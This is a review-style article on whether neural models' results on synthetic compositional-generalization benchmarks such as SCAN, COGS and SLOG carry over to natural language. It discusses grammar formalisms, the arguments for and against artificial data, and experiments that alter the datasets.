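# Whether results on SCAN and other synthetic tests of compositional generalization hold for natural language

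## What SCAN tests and what transfer to natural language would mean

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. A person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", can follow the instruction "dax twice" the first time they hear it, because they know "twice" from its use with other verbs. Since the 1980s, Jerry Fodor and other critics have argued that neural networks, which learn associations from examples, lack this ability.

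SCAN, introduced by Lake and Baroni (2017) in *Generalization without Systematicity*, is one of the most widely used tests of compositional generalization. It is a dataset of short navigation commands, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. SCAN is a synthetic benchmark, meaning that its examples come from hand-written rules, while a natural corpus is a collection of text or questions that people wrote or spoke. Researchers asked early on whether findings on synthetic benchmarks hold for natural corpora, and the question is still open. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, objected that SCAN covers only a small part of English grammar, so progress on it might not carry over to natural language.

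### The SCAN grammar

The task in SCAN is a simple case of semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. Each sentence is a command such as "jump left", and its representation is a list of actions. There are thirteen input words and six actions. Researchers mostly test sequence-to-sequence models on SCAN, which are neural networks that turn one sequence of tokens into another.

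The commands come from a context-free grammar. This is a set of rules that each rewrite one category symbol as a sequence of symbols or words, whatever surrounds it. One starts from a single symbol and applies rules until only words remain. The supplement to *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) gives the whole grammar, which fits in five lines (a vertical bar separates alternatives):

```
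C → S and S  |  S after S  |  S
S → V twice  |  V thrice  |  V
V → D[1] opposite D[2]  |  D[1] around D[2]  |  D  |  U
D → turn left  |  turn right  |  U left  |  U right
U → walk  |  look  |  run  |  jump
```

C is a complete command, V a verb phrase, D a verb phrase with a direction, and U a bare verb. The bracketed numbers refer to the first and second elements of D, so that "jump left" can become "jump opposite left". This insertion is not strictly context-free, but this makes no difference because the twenty resulting phrases could be listed as ordinary rules.

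The grammar produces only the commands, so Lake and Baroni add an interpretation rule for each construction to produce the actions. A synchronous grammar can combine the two, using paired rules that build an input sentence and its output at the same time. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) write SCAN's rules in roughly this way in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*. Their rule for "after" pairs "S₁ after S₂" with "S₂ S₁". The numbers mark which phrases correspond, and the order flips because the action that comes last in the command happens first. Here is the derivation of "jump twice after turn left".

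| Rule | Command so far | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C | C |
| C becomes "S₁ after S₂" | S₁ after S₂ | S₂ S₁ |
| S₁ becomes "V₁ twice" | V₁ twice after S₂ | S₂ V₁ V₁ |
| V₁ becomes U₁ | U₁ twice after S₂ | S₂ U₁ U₁ |
| U₁ becomes "jump" | jump twice after S₂ | S₂ I_JUMP I_JUMP |
| S₂ becomes V₂, then D₂ | jump twice after D₂ | D₂ I_JUMP I_JUMP |
| D₂ becomes "turn left" | jump twice after turn left | I_TURN_LEFT I_JUMP I_JUMP |

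The rule for "twice" repeats V₁ in the output. A strict synchronous grammar does not allow this because each symbol must have exactly one partner on the other side, so Shaw and colleagues call the slightly broader kind that does "quasi-synchronous".

The size of the dataset follows from the rules. Four verbs with two directions give eight directed phrases, and "turn left" and "turn right" bring these to ten. Each of the ten can stand as it is, take "opposite" or take "around", which makes thirty, and the four bare verbs bring the total to 34 verb phrases. Each of those occurs alone, with "twice" or with "thrice", so there are 34 × 3 = 102 phrases of type S. A command is either one of these or a pair of them with "and" or "after" in between:

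102 + 2 × 102² = 102 + 20,808 = 20,910

SCAN's grammar has no recursion, meaning that no category can contain another instance of itself, so the set of commands is finite and the longest have nine words. English has recursion. "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" contains a sentence inside a sentence inside a sentence, and a speaker can keep adding more.

### The splits and the first results

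SCAN is interesting mainly for how researchers split it into training and test examples. They choose each split so that the test requires a particular generalization, and they report exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs identical to the reference answer. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, in 180 configurations and reported the best result for each split.

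On a random split, the best network reached 99.8% accuracy when trained on 80% of the commands. With 4%, accuracy was still about 93%. These scores are weaker evidence of composition than they seem, because even with 2%, every test command without a conjunction had also appeared in the training data, either alone or as half of a longer command, so mostly just the pairings were new.

The length split trains networks on the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tests them on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best network's accuracy on the test was 20.8%. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to the right length, that network's accuracy rose to 60.2%, so stopping too early explains a good part of the failure but not all of it.

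In the "jump" split, the training data contain the one-word command "jump" and every command without that verb. The test set consists of the 7,706 longer commands that contain "jump". The networks had seen "twice" and "around left" with other verbs in training, but the best network got only 1.2% of the test commands right. The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training outputs. The action I_TURN_LEFT also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left" and "run around left", so the networks had seen it in many contexts, but they had seen I_JUMP only as the answer to "jump".

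Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, conceded that failure on the "jump" split arguably has more to do with learning a usable representation of a new word than with composition. They therefore built splits using only well-practised words. In the "around right" split, the training data include many commands with "around" or "right", such as "jump around left" and "walk right", but no verb followed by "around right". Accuracy on the held-out commands was 2.46%. When they held out only "jump around right" and left the phrase in training with the other three verbs, accuracy was 98.43%. It was nearly perfect even when the phrase appeared in training with just one other verb. So the network could extend the pattern from one verb to another, but it did not assemble the pattern from "around" and "right".

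These scores are all out of date. By 2020 several specialised architectures had reached 100% on more than one of the splits. Mannekote (2024), in *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models*, reports that a 2022 language model reached at least 99% on every split after seeing just 14 worked examples, with a prompt that broke each command into smaller problems. The early scores still matter because they started a line of research, and because the arguments over what they mean also apply to its later tests.

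### The other datasets

Five more datasets recur in this literature. People wrote the questions in two of them, GeoQuery and Spider; rules generated the rest.

| Dataset | Input | Output | Size | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | navigation commands | action sequences | 20,910 | rules |
| COGS | English sentences | logical forms | 24,155 training, 21,000 generalization | rules |
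| SLOG | English sentences | logical forms | 32,755 training, 17,000 generalization | rules |
| CFQ | questions on films, people and companies | database queries (SPARQL) | 239,357 | rules |
| GeoQuery | questions on US geography | database queries | 877 | people |
| Spider | questions on 200 databases | database queries (SQL) | 10,181 | people |

COGS was Kim and Linzen's attempt to move a step closer to English. Its sentences come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, one whose rules carry probabilities so that a program can sample from it. The sentence types it covers make up 70–80% of the English sentences in five corpora, by an earlier count that they cite. The output is a logical form. For the input

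"A hedgehog ate the cake."

the output is

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each x stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the corresponding word, counting from zero. So x2 is an eating event. Its agent is the hedgehog, and its theme, the thing eaten, is the cake. The asterisk marks "the" rather than "a".

In the COGS training data, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but the test set contains sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. This tests lexical generalization, which means using a known word in a position where it did not occur in training. The subject-verb-object pattern is familiar from training, so a model could succeed by putting the noun in a familiar position. SCAN's "jump" split also tests lexical generalization.

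Structural generalization means using a known phrase structure in a position where it did not occur in training. COGS has training sentences such as "Noah ate the cake on the plate", in which a noun phrase with a prepositional phrase attached is always an object. The test has sentences such as "The cake on the table burned", where such a phrase is the subject. The training sentences fit both the general rule NP → NP PP (a noun phrase may consist of a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase) and a narrower rule that applies only to objects. Kim and Linzen count the general rule as correct, arguing that children learn it even though they most likely do not hear modifiers in every position either.

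COGS tested three models without pretraining: a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and two versions of the LSTM, an older recurrent design. All three scored 96–99% on ordinary held-out sentences but 16–35% on the generalization set, and they scored at or near zero on its structural cases. The overall score can hide these structural failures because 18 of the 21 kinds of generalization in COGS are lexical. Each kind has 1,000 test sentences, so a model could score 86% without getting a single structural case right.

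*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS for that reason. It has 17 structural cases, 14 of them new. Some vary how deeply phrases nest. Others put a relative clause in a new role (training includes "Noah saw the cat that froze", and the test includes "The cat that froze smiled") or contain a question about a part of the sentence that no training question covered. The best Transformer, which was pretrained, reached 40.6% accuracy, and a parser with explicit representations of linguistic structure reached 70.8%. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reports 90.7% for a system that combines a pretrained network with fixed grammar rules.

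*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a dataset that pairs each question with a query to Freebase, a large public database of facts. A typical question asks whether a certain person's spouse produced a certain film. The names and facts are real, as the phrase "realistic data" in the paper's full title suggests, but rules generate every question. CFQ is best known for its method of splitting the data, which keeps the basic elements of the training and test sets similar while making their combinations as different as possible.

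GeoQuery is much smaller and older. A question such as "which rivers are in Ohio" corresponds to the query

`answer(intersection(river, loc_2(m0)))`

where m0 is a placeholder for the name of the state. The query takes the set of rivers, takes the set of things located in m0, and returns what the two have in common. Its structure is as regular as anything in SCAN. The irregularity is on the side of the question, since people have many ways of asking for the same thing. Among the correspondences that Shaw and colleagues' program extracted from the data, one maps "towns" to `cities`, and another maps the wording "have … running through them" to an intersection of two sets.

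Eleven computer science students wrote the questions and matching queries in *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) without templates, which took about 1,000 hours. One question asks for the average distance and price of "all flights from la", and the query has to look for "los angeles". Converting "la" to "los angeles" has nothing to do with composition. Yu and colleagues' scoring ignores such values, but under plain exact-match accuracy a model that writes "la" in the query gets no credit for the rest.

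Even the datasets written by people differ from everyday language. For Spider, Yu and colleagues asked students to cover a list of query constructions and avoid vague questions, and native speakers then corrected the wording. Spider is natural in that people chose the words, but its designers largely decided what they asked about.

### What might transfer

The claim that SCAN results "hold" for natural language may be about a model's score, the ranking of several models, the gain from a method, or an explanation of why models fail. One of these can hold when another does not, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

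A score transfers if a model that does well or badly on the synthetic test does the same on a comparable natural one. Lake and Baroni made a first attempt to check this, which they call a proof of concept. They trained a network to translate short English sentences into French, and included "I am daxy" and its translation 1,000 times in the training data. They then tested the invented adjective in eight other sentences, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy". The network translated one of the eight correctly, compared with all eight when the adjective was "tired". This fits the "jump" result, but it is a test of one word, and "tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions in training. Scores are also hard to compare more generally, because questions that people write contain abbreviations, synonyms and odd phrasings, so a low score on them may not be a failure of composition.

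Rankings avoid part of this problem. Suppose two models score 90% and 60% on a SCAN split, and 50% and 30% on a similar split of GeoQuery. The scores haven't carried over, but the ranking has, which is what matters to someone using SCAN to choose between models. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) use this kind of agreement in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* to measure whether different benchmarks for compositional generalization lead to the same conclusions.

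The gain from a method is the difference in performance between a model with some change, such as a new architecture or extra training data, and the same model without it. Gains on SCAN are easy to misread because a method can exploit SCAN's peculiarities. Lake and Baroni noted in the original SCAN paper that special copying mechanisms, or special ways of setting up the representation of a new word, might solve their tasks but be unlikely to help elsewhere. Shaw and colleagues point out that some of the methods for SCAN are difficult even to run on questions that people wrote, because they need a list matching input words to actions or a grammar that mimics the training data.

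An explanation for a result on a synthetic test can hold for natural language even when the result itself does not. Kim and Linzen concluded from COGS that composing structures is inherently hard for Transformers and LSTMs, and that better results would require models with a stronger built-in bias towards structure. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) dispute this in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They attribute the failure to low type diversity, meaning that the training data contain few different grammar rules or words that build a given category. COGS has many nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase, which they say is why its lexical cases are easy and its structural cases are hard.

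Both accounts fit the original COGS scores, but they imply different results for natural language. If the architecture is at fault, models trained on ordinary text should show the same weakness, however varied the text is. If the cause is too little type diversity in the training data, those models should do much better, since ordinary text is full of noun phrases with adjectives, relative clauses, plurals and possessives. A score of zero on COGS would then be a poor guide to how a model handles English, even though type diversity would explain the model's performance on both.

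## Arguments for and against testing with artificial grammars

Critics of artificial grammars object to their mathematical form, the properties of language they leave out, how little of English they cover, and how far their sentences are from anything people need to say. A better grammar would fix only some of these problems, so it helps to consider them separately. Datasets built from artificial grammars are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) evaluates a training method on four standard benchmarks, SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery.

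### Formal power

One claim is that natural languages are too complex for context-free grammars, so a test built from such a grammar can't represent them. The premise is true of at least one language. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence against the context-freeness of natural language*, proved it for Swiss German, using subordinate clauses like this one:

```
mer   d'chind        em Hans    es huus        lönd   hälfe   aastriiche
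we    the children   Hans       the house      let    help    paint
      (accusative)   (dative)   (accusative)
```

It means "we let the children help Hans paint the house". Each verb determines the case of its object. "Let" and "paint" take the accusative, and "help" takes the dative. The children go with "let", Hans with "help" and the house with "paint", so lines drawn between the objects and their verbs would cross. A context-free rule can introduce an object and its verb together, but anything later rules add goes between them, so the pairs nest like brackets.

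Shieber's proof considers clauses with any number of accusative objects, followed by any number of dative ones, followed by the matching verbs in the same order. If there are m accusative and n dative objects, there must be m verbs like "let" and n like "help". Writing one letter for each kind of word, and leaving out the fixed words around them, gives the pattern

aᵐ bⁿ cᵐ dⁿ

This is a standard example of a language that no context-free grammar can generate. Selecting sentences of one simple form from a context-free language and replacing their words with letters always yields another context-free language, so Swiss German can't be context-free either. The evidence came from four native speakers, who judged 62 clauses and agreed on the vast majority, though Shieber admits that this was not a controlled experiment.

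Shieber's proof that Swiss German is not context-free assumes no upper limit on the number of verbs in a row. If speakers could manage only a hundred, the language would be context-free. Shieber rejects this objection because the same reasoning would make every natural language finite. That is a reasonable answer in a theory of grammar, but every test set is finite, and one could list all of SCAN's commands or all the sentences in a Swiss German corpus. The benchmarks are also in English, and by Shieber's account other linguists had refuted the published arguments that English is not context-free.

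Context-free rules are too weak for the outputs of these benchmarks. SCAN's "twice" copies a phrase, as the derivation above showed, and COGS requires variable binding. In the logical form for "A hedgehog ate the cake", x4 has to appear in both `cake(x4)` and `eat.theme(x2, x4)`, and its number depends on the position of "cake" in the sentence. Moisio and colleagues point out that even a quasi-synchronous grammar can't do this. Earlier programs for generating COGS added the variables in a separate step based on word order, which made the process brittle and hard to extend. Moisio and colleagues instead used Grammatical Framework, a system for writing grammars whose rules are functions that can pass variables to one another. A designer could also use it to write the crossing pattern of Swiss German, so a lack of formal power is fixable.

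### What the sentences leave out

Artificial grammars leave out the irregular parts of language, and this problem is harder to fix. Moisio and colleagues list synonymy, words with several meanings, idioms and irregular verb forms among the properties of natural languages that diagnostic datasets mostly exclude. In SCAN, every command has exactly one interpretation. COGS contains sentences that are ambiguous in English, but its labels always resolve the ambiguity in the same way. In "Emma saw a cat in a house beside a table", either the cat or the house might be beside the table. COGS attaches each prepositional phrase to the noun just before it, so only the reading with the house beside the table counts as correct.

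Many rules of English also have exceptions. English speakers accept both "Jane shipped the cake to John" and "Jane shipped John the cake", but they accept "Emma donated the book to the museum" and reject "Emma donated the museum the book". COGS tests whether a model can extend this alternation to a verb seen in only one of the two forms. As Kim and Linzen acknowledge, it includes only verbs that alternate. A model that applied the pattern to every verb could therefore get a perfect score and still accept sentences that English speakers reject.

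Some of these omissions may make the test harder. In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare. Moisio and colleagues cite findings that this long tail of rare items, along with synonyms and homonyms, helps Transformers learn from examples in a prompt. If these features also help models learn to compose, a low score on a grammar without them may understate what a model could do with real text.

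### Coverage

Kim and Linzen doubted SCAN mainly because of its limited coverage. Its commands contain nothing like the relation between "The glass shattered" and "Liam shattered the jigsaw", where the thing that breaks is the subject of one sentence and the object of the other, so a perfect score on SCAN provides no evidence about such cases. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) similarly argues that many methods reach near-perfect accuracy on SCAN and COGS but depend either on extra generated training data or on drastic changes to the architecture that nobody has shown to scale beyond these benchmarks. This is a gap in the evidence, and the methods might still work elsewhere.

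Artificial datasets also differ in the kinds of generalization they test. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) compares them on a scale that the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity is the ability to handle new sentences in which each word appears in a position it held in training. Strong systematicity requires using words in new positions, including inside embedded clauses. According to the paper, SCAN's first split probably tests only the weak kind, but every generalization case in COGS requires the strong kind. The objection that SCAN is too narrow therefore doesn't automatically apply to COGS.

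Hand-written rules can guarantee examples of rare constructions that a corpus might miss, which is partly why Kim and Linzen chose them for COGS. But the rules can also produce sentences more complex than people can handle. COGS tests nesting at depths of 3 to 12, while the studies Kim and Linzen cite find that people use and understand about 3 to 5 levels. To check whether the extreme cases were to blame for the models' failures, they scored depths of 3 to 5 separately from greater depths. The models failed almost completely on both, with at most 3% accuracy at depths of 3 to 5.

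### Ecological validity

Even a grammar with wide coverage may produce sentences that nobody has any reason to say. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) discuss this problem in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, which concerns systems that let people search a database or instruct a robot in ordinary language. They take the term "ecological validity" from psychology, where it means the degree to which findings generalize to naturally occurring situations. In their ideal procedure, researchers start with people who need help with a task and collect their requests while a human plays the part of the machine. The researchers then train a model on those requests and ask the users how satisfied they are with the model.

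They describe five common departures from this procedure, the first of which is the use of synthetic language. One of their examples is BabyAI, whose instructions come from a context-free grammar, as SCAN's do. Its designers had to restrict words like "and" and "then" to keep the instructions readable. Without such restrictions, a grammar can produce questions that are hard to follow and that it is hard to imagine anyone asking. One question in CFQ, for example, asks whether a man's sibling married one person, influenced three members of a film's crew, and also influenced somebody else. Synthetic datasets also use pronouns only in very restricted ways, and SCAN and COGS consist entirely of isolated sentences. In one small corpus of conversations with a database, by contrast, 36% of the questions depended on what came before.

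Replacing an artificial grammar with human-written questions does not by itself make a test ecologically valid, because the other departures from ecological validity affect data written by people. De Vries and colleagues criticise Spider because the students who wrote its questions did not want to know the answers, and some questions are close to literal translations of the database query. They also describe a dataset of questions about images, partly inspired by the needs of blind people, for which sighted workers wrote questions to try to defeat a "smart robot". When other researchers collected questions from blind people, 21% required reading text in the picture, and existing models struggled with them.

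This criticism is strongest against claims about practical usefulness. Testing whether a network can learn a rule at all doesn't require sentences that a customer would type. De Vries and colleagues accept something like this distinction. They think artificial tasks can be good for working on conceptual advances but are unsuitable for incremental research, because nobody can tell whether small improvements will carry over to real applications.

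### The case for control

The main advantage of an artificial grammar is that the experimenter knows which parts of the test are new to the model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that for models trained on huge collections of text, it is nearly impossible to rule out that the training data contained the pattern being tested. In COGS, by contrast, Kim and Linzen know that "hedgehog" occurs in just one training sentence. When they raised the number of such examples from one to 100, all three of their models improved significantly on lexical generalization. This control requires training the model from scratch, since pretraining data probably contains "hedgehog" in every grammatical position.

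Control also helps researchers work out why a model failed. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, argue that results on natural data are inconclusive whether a model does well or badly. It may do well by relying on memory or shortcuts. It may also do badly despite being able to compose, because its training data gave it too little reason to. Nobody knows how much composition a task like predicting the next word requires, so a failure shows only that this particular trained model did not compose.

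Moisio and colleagues note that when a model makes a mistake on natural text, it may have failed to learn either the regular structure of the language or the exceptions that obscure it (synonyms, idioms and irregular forms). Suppose a system translates "the old farmer kicked the bucket" literally when the farmer in fact died. The translation is wrong, but the system has combined the meanings of the words correctly. Another system might give the idiomatic translation when the farmer really did kick a bucket, because it has stored the phrase as a unit. An accuracy score does not distinguish between these opposite errors.

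To avoid this, Hupkes and colleagues designed an artificial language, PCFG SET, with no idioms or other exceptions. Each input is a series of operations on strings of letters, and the output is the result. For example,

`append swap F G H , repeat I J`

produces `H G F I J I J`. The "swap" operation exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, "repeat" doubles I J, and "append" joins the two results. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates the inputs, and Hupkes and colleagues adjusted its probabilities so that the lengths of the inputs and the depths of their parse trees match those in a corpus of English sentences. A controlled dataset can thus be realistic in some chosen respects.

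They also thought that earlier artificial tests had not been clear enough about what they measured, so they separated five properties:

- **Systematicity** is the ability to recombine known parts.
- **Productivity** is the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training.
- **Substitutivity** means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the output unchanged.
- **Localism** means that the model works out the meaning of each part before combining it with the rest.
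- **Overgeneralisation** is the tendency to apply a rule to its exceptions, as when children say "goed" for "went".

In the overgeneralisation test, researchers deliberately add exceptions to the training data and watch when the model starts to learn them. Artificial data can therefore include irregularity, and unlike with natural data, the researchers know which examples are irregular.

Localism shows why composition is harder to define for natural language than for an artificial grammar. In arithmetic, replacing (2 + 3) with 5 in 14 − (2 + 3) does not change the result, and PCFG SET works the same way. In natural language, this kind of substitution can fail in sentences about beliefs. On one influential view, any two logical truths have the same meaning because they hold in exactly the same possible situations. But Peter may believe a simple one and have no opinion about a complicated one,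 so swapping them after "Peter thinks that" can turn a true sentence into a false one. Hupkes and colleagues call the strictly local account highly controversial for natural language. A model that fails their localism test has departed from the rules of PCFG SET, but it may be processing its input in a way that would suit English.

### Why the other properties cannot be removed

Moisio and colleagues accept the reasons for control but think researchers have pursued it in the wrong way when designing diagnostic datasets. They argue that a dataset can't isolate composition, as researchers have tried to do, because composition is an abstract property and any real dataset has to combine it with others. A dataset must have a particular number of nouns and a particular set of ways to build a noun phrase. A logical form needs names for its variables and an order for its terms, even when every order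 means the same thing. Each of these choices can affect the score. If designers don't vary a choice, it still has an influence, but they are less likely to notice it.

Even with complete knowledge of the training data, the cause of a failure can remain open to dispute, as it does for the nested sentences in COGS. In this grammar, a sentence can't get much deeper without also getting longer, so its logical form needs variable numbers that the model has not had to produce in training. Kim and Linzen considered whether this explained the failures and concluded that it mostly did not. The structure was right and the numbering wrong in only 0.5% of the errors, while the model stopped too early in 90.3%. Moisio and colleagues nonetheless follow later researchers in treating these cases as practically impossible for this kind of model because of the new variable names. The error counts don't fully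 rule out this explanation, since a model that can't produce the next symbol might well stop there.

Artificial grammars can also reintroduce ambiguity by accident. SLOG was designed to give each sentence one meaning, but combining relative clauses with verbs like "give" produced a few sentences with two. In "Emma sold a sandwich that the boy gave Emily to the girl", the girl is presumably the buyer, but the grammar also allows a reading in which the boy gave Emily to the sandwich. People rule out that reading using knowledge of the world, and a model trained only on SLOG has very little of it.

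Moisio and colleagues recommend mapping the properties that affect generalization and controlling for them when comparing models. Interactions between the properties make this harder. For example, adding plural nouns to a past-tense dataset does not introduce subject-verb agreement, because "a mouse walked" and "mice walked" have the same verb form. Adding the present tense to a dataset with only singular nouns does not introduce it either. With both additions, a model has to distinguish "a mouse walks" from "mice walk", and a study that varied one property at a time would miss this. Moisio and colleagues' own experiments follow the recommendation for one property, type diversity, but they leave the effects of real variation and ambiguity to future work.

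### What a "first step" has to show

Hupkes and colleagues think that researchers should agree on what compositional behaviour is and how to test for it before returning to natural data, which they eventually want to do. They do not claim that results on PCFG SET hold for English. Their defence of artificial grammars is more modest than the claim that such grammars can stand in for natural language, but it still requires substantial assumptions.

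A result on an artificial grammar remains a hypothesis about natural language until somebody tests it there, as three of the paper's four authors later did with machine translation. The defence works well for a new idea that a researcher tries first on SCAN, but much less well for a long series of methods that each improve the SCAN score by a few points, which is the kind of research that de Vries and colleagues advise against.

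The defence also needs some reason to think that failure on the small language predicts failure on the large one. A network that can't combine thirteen words might still manage English, because the small language, though it has fewer rules, may give less evidence for each of them, as COGS does for subjects like "the cake on the table". (Whether it is fair to test a rule with so little support is disputed.) Hupkes and colleagues worry that natural data may not do enough to make a model compose, and the same worry applies here to artificial data. Anyone who draws a conclusion about English from such a failure therefore has to show that the artificial training data supported the right rule at least as well as ordinary text would.

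Finally, calling the step "needed" implies that it has to come first. That would be wrong if researchers could get enough control over real text directly, for instance by parsing a corpus and keeping chosen combinations out of the training set. Artificial languages may not need to come first for definitions either. Localism is easy to define and test on an artificial language, but researchers can only learn whether it is desirable by studying natural language. The best argument for starting with artificial data is therefore that researchers can easily find faults in a test, such as the variable numbering in COGS, before applying it to real text, where the same faults would be much harder to see.

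### How researchers divide

McCurdy and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, surveyed researchers in the field about these questions. They define compositional behaviour roughly as giving the correct output for a whole input whenever the model gives correct outputs for the input's parts, alone or in other combinations. Respondents broadly accepted this definition, agreed that the models of the time fell short of it, and doubted that scale alone would solve the problem, but they were split on how to proceed.

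One statement in the survey is that current methods for analysing behaviour are sufficient to assess whether a model can behave compositionally, with SCAN, COGS, CFQ and PCFG among the examples. A researcher might reject this because the languages are artificial, and would want to replace SCAN with natural text. Another might reject it, and object to tests on natural text too, because they think no test of outputs is enough without finding interpretable parts inside the model. The survey covers that view in separate statements.

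## Experiments that change the artificial grammar

To find out why a model failed on SCAN or COGS, a researcher can keep the task, change one property of the generated data, and train the same kind of model again. If the score changes a lot when the property has nothing to do with composition, like the names of the variables in a logical form, the original score partly measured that property. Researchers have varied the direction of the task, the number of verbs, the notation for meanings and the variety of phrases. Most of these changes helped models that had failed, but the earliest one made the task harder.

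### Reversing SCAN

A model can answer a SCAN command piece by piece without keeping track of what it has already written. For "jump thrice and turn left", it can write I_JUMP three times and then I_TURN_LEFT. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, suspected that SCAN therefore favours models too simple for realistic tasks. They reversed the dataset to create NACS, in which the model receives a sequence of actions and has to write a command that produces it.

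The pairs are the same as in SCAN, but the words of the output now depend on one another. For example, four left turns can be written as "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice". After "turn around left" the model should stop, but after "turn opposite left" it should add "twice". Either command counts as correct because the scoring converts it back into actions.

Bastings and colleagues then removed the connection that feeds a recurrent network's previous output word back into the network. The table gives percent accuracy for a GRU (a type of recurrent network) with attention, which lets it use information from particular input words.

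| Network | SCAN, random split | NACS, random split | SCAN, "turn left" | NACS, "turn left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100.0 | 99.8 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| Connection cut | 100.0 | 51.2 | 90.8 | 16.9 |

Cutting the connection did not lower accuracy on SCAN's random split and raised it on the "turn left" split, but it lowered accuracy sharply on NACS. A network can therefore score high on SCAN by translating word by word. Word-by-word translation does not solve the "jump" split, where the intact network got 12.5% and the cut one 0.7%. After the researchers added 32 longer "jump" commands to the training data, both networks scored above 99% on SCAN, but on NACS the intact network reached only 42.0% and the cut one 10.9%.

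The intact network also translated better between English and French, in both directions, but only by about two points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. NACS therefore ranks the networks correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference in translation. Bastings and colleagues also repeated Lake and Baroni's "daxy" test, on which the original network got one sentence of eight right. Their own network, with attention and a different training procedure, got 70.8% right on average. The first evidence that failures on SCAN carry over to translation thus depended heavily on the details of one network.

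### Adding verbs

SCAN's "jump" split has only three other verbs from which a model can learn how verbs behave. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules as "walk", and removed some of the original examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still occurred only as a one-word command, and the test set did not change. Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until standard sequence-to-sequence models were nearly perfect. In a harder version, ten verbs occurred only as one-word commands, alongside 100 ordinary verbs, and the best Transformer scored 94.5%.

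A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. As the number of verbs grew, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, which may be why the network began to treat "jump" like the others. Another experiment kept the same verbs but changed the action for "jump" from I_JUMP to I_WALK in both training and test data. A Transformer then scored close to 100%. This supports Lake and Baroni's view that "turn left" was easier than "jump" because its action was already familiar.

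How the examples were distributed across verbs also mattered. Models did poorly when Patel and colleagues trained them on a very uneven set, in which a tenth of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, three tenths had ten each, and the rest had one each. When the examples were spread evenly over many verbs, 2,000 were enough for high accuracy, less than a fifth of the number in the original training set.

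They also trained a Transformer on 50 verbs first and then on the original SCAN data. The network did very poorly on "jump" when the second round of training could change the whole network, but its accuracy was nearly perfect when that round could change only the embeddings and the output layer. The network had apparently learned a rule in the first round that applied to new verbs, and further training on three verbs damaged it.

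Patel and colleagues conclude that standard networks have some bias towards composition, though a weaker one than specialized architectures, which can generalize from SCAN's original three verbs. The "jump" split measures whether a model can generalize from very few verbs, which is reasonable to test but a much narrower ability than composition.

### Generating languages at random

Altering SCAN by hand yields only a few artificial languages, all closely related. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) generated 2,800 languages at random. Each comes from a finite-state transducer, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and writes an output symbol at each move. The machines had 10 to 100 states. The researchers sampled at least 20,000 input-output pairs from each machine and trained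 an LSTM on 80% of the pairs.

The networks tended to learn a language either completely or not at all. They needed about 400 training examples of each possible move between states, and when some moves had fewer, they mostly failed on the test examples. A larger network needed fewer examples.

SCAN does not fit this pattern. A transducer for SCAN needs 7,728 states, partly because of commands like "jump twice after turn left", where the machine must store the whole first phrase until it has output the actions for the second. SCAN's commands have no more than nine words, so a training set of about 16,000 commands uses each move at most about 20 times on average. That is far below 400, yet the network learned a random split of SCAN almost perfectly.

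Valvoda and colleagues think the number of moves is the wrong measure of SCAN's complexity, because a very small synchronous grammar generates the whole dataset. They suggest a better measure might count how often the training data use each grammar rule. Their experiments used only random splits, so they test how much data a network needs to learn a language, not how it handles combinations deliberately withheld from training. Still, the results are a reason not to treat SCAN as a typical artificial language, let alone as a stand-in for a natural one.

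### Changing the notation for meanings

The same meaning can be written in many ways, but COGS counts an output as correct only if it exactly matches one particular form. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) tested how much this matters. COGS writes each variable as three symbols (an x, an underscore and a number), and the first two carry no information. Deleting those two raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences such as "James rolled Paula", where the object is a name that appears in training only by itself.

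Wu and colleagues also experimented with the nested sentences in COGS, where Kim and Linzen had mostly ruled out unfamiliar variable numbers as the cause of failure. They joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which produced longer outputs and higher variable numbers but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeply nested sentences then rose far above the best published results. Nesting was therefore not the main obstacle, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new numbers from that of length.

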